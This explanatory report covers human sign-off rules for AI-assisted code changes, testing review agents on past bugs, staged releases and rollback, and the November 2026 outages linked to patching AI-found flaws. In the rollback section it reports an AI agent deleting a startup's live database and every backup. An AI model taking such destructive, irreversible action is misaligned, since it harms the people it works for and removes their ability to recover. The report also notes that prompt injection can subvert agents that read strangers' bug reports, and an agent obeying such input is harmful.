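The best-known rule requiring human approval of AI-assisted changes may not exist. In March 2026, after a series of outages, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Amazon denied that it was introducing new approval requirements, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) adds that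 the newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document, and that only the earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon does confirm that its cloud division introduced a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", after an incident in December 2025, The Stack reports. The reported wording does not define who counts as a peer.

### Whether an AI counts as the second person

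Many security standards require two people to agree to a change, so that nobody can slip harmful code into a product alone. SLSA is a framework for judging how securely an organisation produces software. The highest level in its *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree, and defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI can't be one of the two. One colleague has to approve a change that a developer submits, but two people have to approve a change that an agent submits under its own account.

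An organisation can grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates a program's external packages. By definition, no one person can influence a trusted robot's identity or code. The definition doesn't mention prompt injection, so a team should be cautious about using this exception for an agent that reads strangers' bug reports.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has closed a similar gap by adding the word "human" to its approval requirement. Its *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2025), a draft from February 2025, required at least one "non-author approval" before a merge. In August 2026, its *OSPS Baseline checklist* (2026) required a "non-author human approval". The requirement belongs to the strictest of the checklist's three levels, so many projects don't have to meet it.

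The shop also takes card payments, which have their own security standard, PCI DSS. If a company reviews its code manually, someone other than the author must do the review and management must approve the change before release, according to the copy of the standard at WithPCI. In separate guidance on AI, the council behind the standard, PCI SSC, reasons that an AI system shouldn't give management-level approval because it can't accept responsibility. The council also advises against automating the whole path from writing code to releasing it. An AI may still inform the decision, and where the risk allows, a responsible person may approve a whole class of actions in advance.

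SOC 2, a common audit of how a company protects customers' data, seems more permissive about merging without a person. Vercel argues that such frameworks require a consistent and documented process for changes, not a manual review of each one. Before expanding its process, Intercom asked its auditors to confirm that it met the requirements. Yet Ona relies on a person's merge as its approval record for the same audit, and Rewind cites SOC 2 as a reason to have a person merge whatever an agent wrote. A company that plans to remove the human reviewer should ask its own auditor before building anything.

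### The case for removing the reviewer, and what it leaves out

Human review is often weak already. Vercel examined its old process and found that people had approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% within five minutes. The average pull request still waited 29 hours to merge. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the size of a typical change doubled, while the share reviewed within a day fell. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if people insist on reading every line, their reading speed limits how much agents can produce. It proposes adapting the amount of review to the risk.

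Removing easy changes from the queue may improve review of the rest. At Vercel, the weekly load per reviewer fell from 13 pull requests to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. However, the share they approved hastily barely changed. The company also changed several things at once, including showing reviewers the model's explanation of the risk.

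An agent can't take over responsibility for a change. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to undo it, even if an AI approved it. This works only if the engineer understands the change well enough to recognise when it has gone wrong.

Knowledge of the code is harder to protect because a team loses it gradually, over many merges. Adams and colleagues judge the trade-off acceptable at Meta for now, since the changes that skip review differ from those that people usually discuss, but they warn that this could shift as automation spreads. Developers seem to value review for other reasons too. At Vercel, people still reviewed 43% of low-risk pull requests when they didn't have to, though most of these reviews contained no comments. Atomic Object notifies the whole team of every pull request, including those that no person has to approve. A team could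 also read a random sample of unattended merges each week to keep up with the code, and might find bugs that haven't caused trouble yet.

Yang and colleagues conclude from CRBugBench that the evidence supports unattended merging only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and that an accountable person should decide on the rest. More changes will probably become suitable as models improve.

### Earning a higher level

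A team can test an agent on its own past bugs before giving the agent any authority. The team traces 50 bugs from its records to the pull requests that introduced them, as in CRBugBench, and hides the later history, which would reveal the fixes. The agent reviews all 50 pull requests with the same settings as in daily use. This costs about $150 at the average price of Opus 5 in CRBugBench.

Suppose the agent finds 36 of the 50 bugs, or 72%. Another set of 50 would give a somewhat different figure, and the Wilson interval shows how uncertain the result is. If *p* is the share found and *n* the number of bugs, the interval is

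(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 58% to 83%. With 144 of 200 bugs found, also 72%, it would run from 65% to 78%. A test with 50 bugs can expose a poor agent, but it can't reliably rank two good ones.

The team should look more closely at the 14 missed bugs. Perhaps 11 were in payment or login code, which a person would have read anyway. The other three would have merged without a person reading them, and the team can check what harm each one caused. It should also replay some changes that caused no trouble, to see how many the agent would have held up.

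The next step is a trial in which the agent's decisions have no effect. Vercel's model first labelled changes silently for about three weeks while the company adjusted the model's instructions. Engineers could then see the labels and object to them before low-risk changes began to skip review. Deciding in advance when to stop makes bad results harder to explain away. Vercel had decided to stop if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate, or if the team turned against the experiment.

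Rewind required 90% agreement between its agent and human reviewers before going live, and got about 99% on the changes the agent approved. Agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if people approve most changes without finding anything, an agent that approves everything will also agree with them most of the time.

Suppose the agent merges 300 low-risk changes and no harm comes to light. The true harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 harmless merges in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after *n* merges without harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. Intercom's pilot of just over 100 changes without a revert is therefore compatible with a rate of almost 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless merges.

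If 1% of an agent's changes are harmful, that may be acceptable for help pages, but in payment code with ten changes a week, it would mean about one harmful change every ten weeks. A clean record on documentation is very weak evidence that the agent can safely change payment code, so it has to qualify to merge without a person separately in each tier. Bugs take time to surface, so last week's merges shouldn't count toward the agent's record yet.

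All of this evidence applies only to the model it was gathered on. In CRBugBench, some newer models caught more bugs overall but missed some that their predecessors had found. These losses reached 8.9% for some models but were 1.2% or less for Opus 5. Ona treats a change of model as a policy change, which needs the head of engineering's approval.

The team should replay the same 50 bugs with the new model and compare the results bug by bug. If the new model finds 39 instead of 36, it may have caught seven that the old model missed and missed four that the old model caught. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to the new one 27% of the time, so the higher total is weak evidence of improvement. The four newly missed bugs may matter more if they were in changes that now merge without a person. If a vendor can switch models without notice, the team can run the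 replay every month and limit the agent to commenting whenever it falls below the agreed score.

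## Releasing fixes and catching what slipped through

An escaped bug is one that passed every check and is found only after the merge or release. Claude Opus 5 and human reviewers together missed nearly 18% of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench, so any team can expect some bugs to escape. The harm depends on how many people receive the faulty version and how long they keep it.

### One percent of customers first

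Suppose 6,000 customers an hour check out at the online shop. A repair agent's latest fix makes the checkout crash for the 5% of customers who have a discount code. Another 1% of checkouts fail regardless of the fix, for ordinary reasons such as a declined card.

In an immediate release, everyone gets the new version at once. In a staged release, the team first gives it to a random 1% of customers and compares their failure rate with everyone else's. If the rates match, the team widens the release to 10%, then half, then all customers.

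Either way, the team needs roughly 200 checkouts on the new version to be fairly sure there is a fault. About 12 of them fail, compared with the two it would normally expect. Reaching that number takes two minutes in the immediate release and more than three hours in the staged one. Most of the harm comes afterwards, while someone reads the alert and reinstalls the old version. If that takes an hour, another 6,000 customers use the faulty checkout in the immediate release, but only 60 in the staged one.

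The number of customers who hit the fault is therefore about

*f*(*n* + *rsT*)

where *f* is the share of customers the fault affects, *n* the number of checkouts needed to notice it, *r* the number of checkouts per hour, *s* the share of customers on the new version, and *T* the hours it takes to undo the release.

| Release | Time until the alarm | Failed checkouts if undoing takes an hour | Failed checkouts if undoing takes a minute |
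|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 2 minutes | 310 | 15 |
| 1% first | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 | 10 |

A one-minute undo protects customers almost as well as staging, as long as the fault sets off an alarm. But if the fix overcharged customers with discount codes instead of crashing, the failure rate would not change. Suppose one in 100 overcharged customers complains. During a full day at 1%, the shop would overcharge 72 people, and there is a 49% chance that none of them would complain. If none did, the release would go to everyone and overcharge 300 customers an hour.

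Silent faults can last a long time. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a code change in February 2025 that stopped some login records from reaching one of Microsoft's security tools. Microsoft fixed the fault more than nine months later. A team can catch some of these faults by watching ordinary business figures as well as errors. At the shop, the average discount per order would fall within hours.

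### Switching off and undoing

A switch, which programmers call a feature flag, lets a team turn off new behaviour without installing anything:

```python
if switch_on("new_checkout", customer_id):
    return new_checkout(order)
return old_checkout(order)
```

The same switch can release the new version to the first 1% of customers. But both versions stay in the code and need testing. Ten such switches have 1,024 possible combinations, so most teams will want to remove a switch once the new version has proved reliable.

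Rolling back a release doesn't reverse all its effects. The shop would still owe refunds, and if the new version had changed the format of stored orders, the old version might be unable to read them. Backups can help, but a team should keep them where no agent can delete them. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) mentions an AI agent that, in April, deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in nine seconds.

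The release system can also have bugs. Microsoft normally releases a change to five groups in turn over several days, starting with test machines that hold no customer data, followed by its own employees. In an outage described in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, that system misread its instructions and sent one change to all five groups at once.

### A fault that weeks of staging missed

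On November 12, 2026, a fix that Microsoft had released in July cut off e-mail for many of its customers. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

The fix was for the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks without seeing problems, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months, according to the preliminary incident report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). But under heavy load, the new code made processes on a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. The effect was worse on machines with many processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used weaker machines with fewer cores (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft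 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026).

In its final report of November 20, Microsoft (2026) says three conditions triggered the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The preliminary report had blamed an unrelated issue for the missing capacity. Microsoft considers this combination of conditions normal and believes its servers would have coped without the July defect. As each server froze, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that barriers meant to keep the failure within one region also didn't work.

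A staged release to 1% of customers doesn't help catch a fault like this, because 1% of customers can't produce a peak load. Three months with every customer on the new version didn't produce one either. A load test on the same machines that serve customers, with peak traffic and some of the servers switched off, would have had a better chance of catching it.

The age of the change also made it hard to undo. A Microsoft executive quoted by Constantin wrote that the company's usual tools, including feature flags, could not quickly reverse it. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. They then brought servers back in batches, because the waiting traffic overloaded each one as soon as it restarted. Recovery was slow for a similar reason in October 2025, when a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) records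 that the outage lasted almost nine hours and that recovery was "gradual by design" to avoid overloading the system again. A team that practises undoing only recent releases will learn little about how long it takes to undo an older one.

### The other outages of November 2026

Within a week of the Microsoft failure, the US aviation authority grounded departures nationwide for more than four hours, and several large banks had trouble with transactions. Apple's online services also failed, and a classified network went down at the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency. Many people suspected an attack, but the US government said it had found no sign of one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages.

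Several officials say AI contributed indirectly to at least some of the outages. AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to install far more patches than before. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Forlini (2026) notes in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

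The link to patching is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the agency's outage to patching. The NSA spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), but both can be true because patching is often part of maintenance. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* identifies the patched software as PHP, a programming language used to run websites. DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reports that the network was apparently working again by November 20.

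The evidence is thinner for the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patching was linked to their outages. Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing, but Stanciuc's outlet had not verified that report. Kitson (2026) reports in *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* that the head of the main US bank regulator called the outage at JPMorgan Chase an "isolated incident" and planned an investigation.

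Woodruff reports that in the aviation failure, a flood of connection attempts made old network equipment unstable, and that investigators were still looking for the root cause days later.

At a hearing on November 18, Clayton called the incidents unrelated. Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were not coincidences, because everyone is "frantically patching systems" (Starks, 2026, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). Both could be right if separate organisations made separate mistakes under the same pressure.

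All of this concerns AI that finds flaws. It doesn't show that AI wrote the patches or that the patches were faulty, since a system can also fail when someone restarts it to install a good one. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. Woodruff thinks developers are releasing AI-written code faster than they can review it, but concedes that nobody can identify a November outage that such code caused.

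### Patch now or test first

An untested patch can break a service, but attackers can exploit the flaw while the patch is being tested. They have AI tools too, and they can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Security staff disagree about whether the recent failures were avoidable. The head of one AI company told Forlini that whoever approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, considers the disruption a phase companies have to go through, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Representative Jim Himes expects more outages but still calls the pace of patching "vital".

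Some flaws are much more urgent than others. Kitson reports that attackers are known to have used just over 1,300, or 1.3%, of the about 100,000 flaws publicly documented in 2026 by late November. The true share is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, and it will be higher still for software that runs almost everywhere. Even so, a team that treats every patch as an emergency will take most of its risks to fix flaws that nobody attacks.

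A rough estimate can identify the urgent patches. If *a* is the chance per day of a successful attack on the flaw, *d* is the number of days testing takes, and *H* is the cost of a successful attack, then waiting costs about *adH*. If testing lowers the chance that the patch breaks the service by *b*, and such a failure costs *B*, then skipping the tests costs *bB*. The table uses invented figures in which testing takes two days and lowers the risk of a $150,000 failure by two percentage points, so skipping it costs $3,000 on average each time.

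| Flaw at the shop | Who can reach it | Known attacks | Chance of attack per day | Cost of an attack | Cost of waiting two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order search leaks all orders | Anyone | Yes | 5% | $2 million | about $200,000 |
| Photo upload can run hidden code | Suppliers who log in | No | 0.1% | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Stock report shows purchase prices | Staff in the office | No | 0.01% | $100,000 | $20 |

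The shop should patch the search at once and test the other two patches before releasing them. Nobody knows these probabilities accurately, but the search would be urgent even if the chance of attack were a tenth of the estimate. If the chances were ten times as high as estimated, the photo upload would become urgent too, while the stock report could still wait.

The shop also has options between the two extremes. It can switch off the order search until it has tested the patch, which annoys customers but leaks nothing, or it can go through the stages in hours instead of days. A security patch needs faster staging than an ordinary fix because every server running the old version remains open to attack. Undoing a bad security patch reopens the hole, so the team should be ready to block the vulnerable feature before going back to the old version.

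In November, organisations were reportedly trying to install many patches at once. If each of 50 patches has a 1% chance of breaking something, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Installing them in groups of five doesn't change that chance, but if something breaks, the team has five patches to check instead of 50.

### What the surveys can't show

In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, 81% said their company had had an outage or other live incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The results come from Undo, which sells debugging tools and so benefits if people worry about bugs. The survey covered only large US and British companies with complex, critical software.

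The 81% is less alarming than it sounds, because large companies make so many changes. Suppose a company releases 2,000 changes in six months, half of them written with AI, and one change in 500 causes an incident, whether a person or AI wrote it. The chance of at least one AI-linked incident is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The company would probably answer yes to Undo's question even though AI had not made its code worse. As AI writes more of the code, nearly every incident will have some link to AI.

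In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders also said that an AI hallucination had led to a misdiagnosis of an issue's root cause. The survey didn't measure how often this happens, but teams need to check an agent's explanation of an outage as much as its review findings.

Woodruff cites three more sets of figures. Each compares groups that differ in more than their use of AI.

| Source, and what it sells | Result | Another possible explanation |
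|---|---|---|
| DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery; Google sells AI coding tools | In 2025, teams that used more AI released more but had less stable releases | Teams under pressure to deliver may adopt AI sooner |
| Faros AI, software for measuring engineering teams | Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% in teams that used AI heavily | Larger pull requests contain more bugs each |
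| CodeRabbit, AI code review | 10.83 issues per AI-written pull request, 6.45 per human one, in 470 pull requests | The AI may have written longer or different changes |

CodeRabbit's figures count problems found in the code, most of which may never have caused an incident. All of these sellers would gain if readers concluded that they need better tools, although Google also has a reason not to make AI look bad. The results agree on the direction, which is a good reason for a team to measure its own results.

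### Measures worth tracking

Lines of code and the number of merged pull requests don't measure escaped bugs. Undo recommends tracking defect rates and time to resolution instead.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped bugs per 100 changes | Assign each bug to the change that caused it, and give every change the same time, such as 90 days, for bugs to appear | Better monitoring finds more bugs and makes the figure look worse |
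| Undone changes per 100 | Count releases rolled back, merges reversed and features switched off because of a fault | It misses bugs that someone fixed with a new edit |
| Time to repair | Record when the harm began, when someone noticed it and when service was normal again | One long outage can dominate the average, so the median is useful too |

Microsoft's July fix would have shown no bugs after 90 days, so the team should add bugs found later to the old figures. It should also keep a separate list of the worst incidents, because a misspelt label and a day without e-mail each add one to the bug count.

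Teams should measure the time between the start of the harm and its discovery separately from the time it takes to undo the change. They need better monitoring if most of the delay comes before anyone notices, and a faster way to undo changes if most of it comes afterwards.

Each measure needs the same figure for human-written changes, sorted by risk. Here are invented results for one quarter at the shop:

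| Changes | By the agent | Escaped bugs | By people | Escaped bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 800 | 8 (1.0%) | 200 | 1 (0.5%) |
| High risk | 100 | 8 (8.0%) | 400 | 20 (5.0%) |
| All | 900 | 16 (1.8%) | 600 | 21 (3.5%) |

The agent let through more bugs per change than people did on both low-risk and high-risk changes. Its overall rate was about half theirs only because most of its changes were low-risk. The shop's counts are so small that the differences within each risk level could also be chance, so the shop would need several more quarters of data before changing what the agent may do. A similar difference in the mix of work may explain part of the gap in Intercom's revert rates.

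Sorting fixes by risk won't remove every difference between the agent's work and the developers', because developers may still keep the trickiest work for themselves. When either could handle a routine bug report, the team can choose at random whether the agent or a developer writes the fix. A later difference in escaped bugs would then be much better evidence about the agent.
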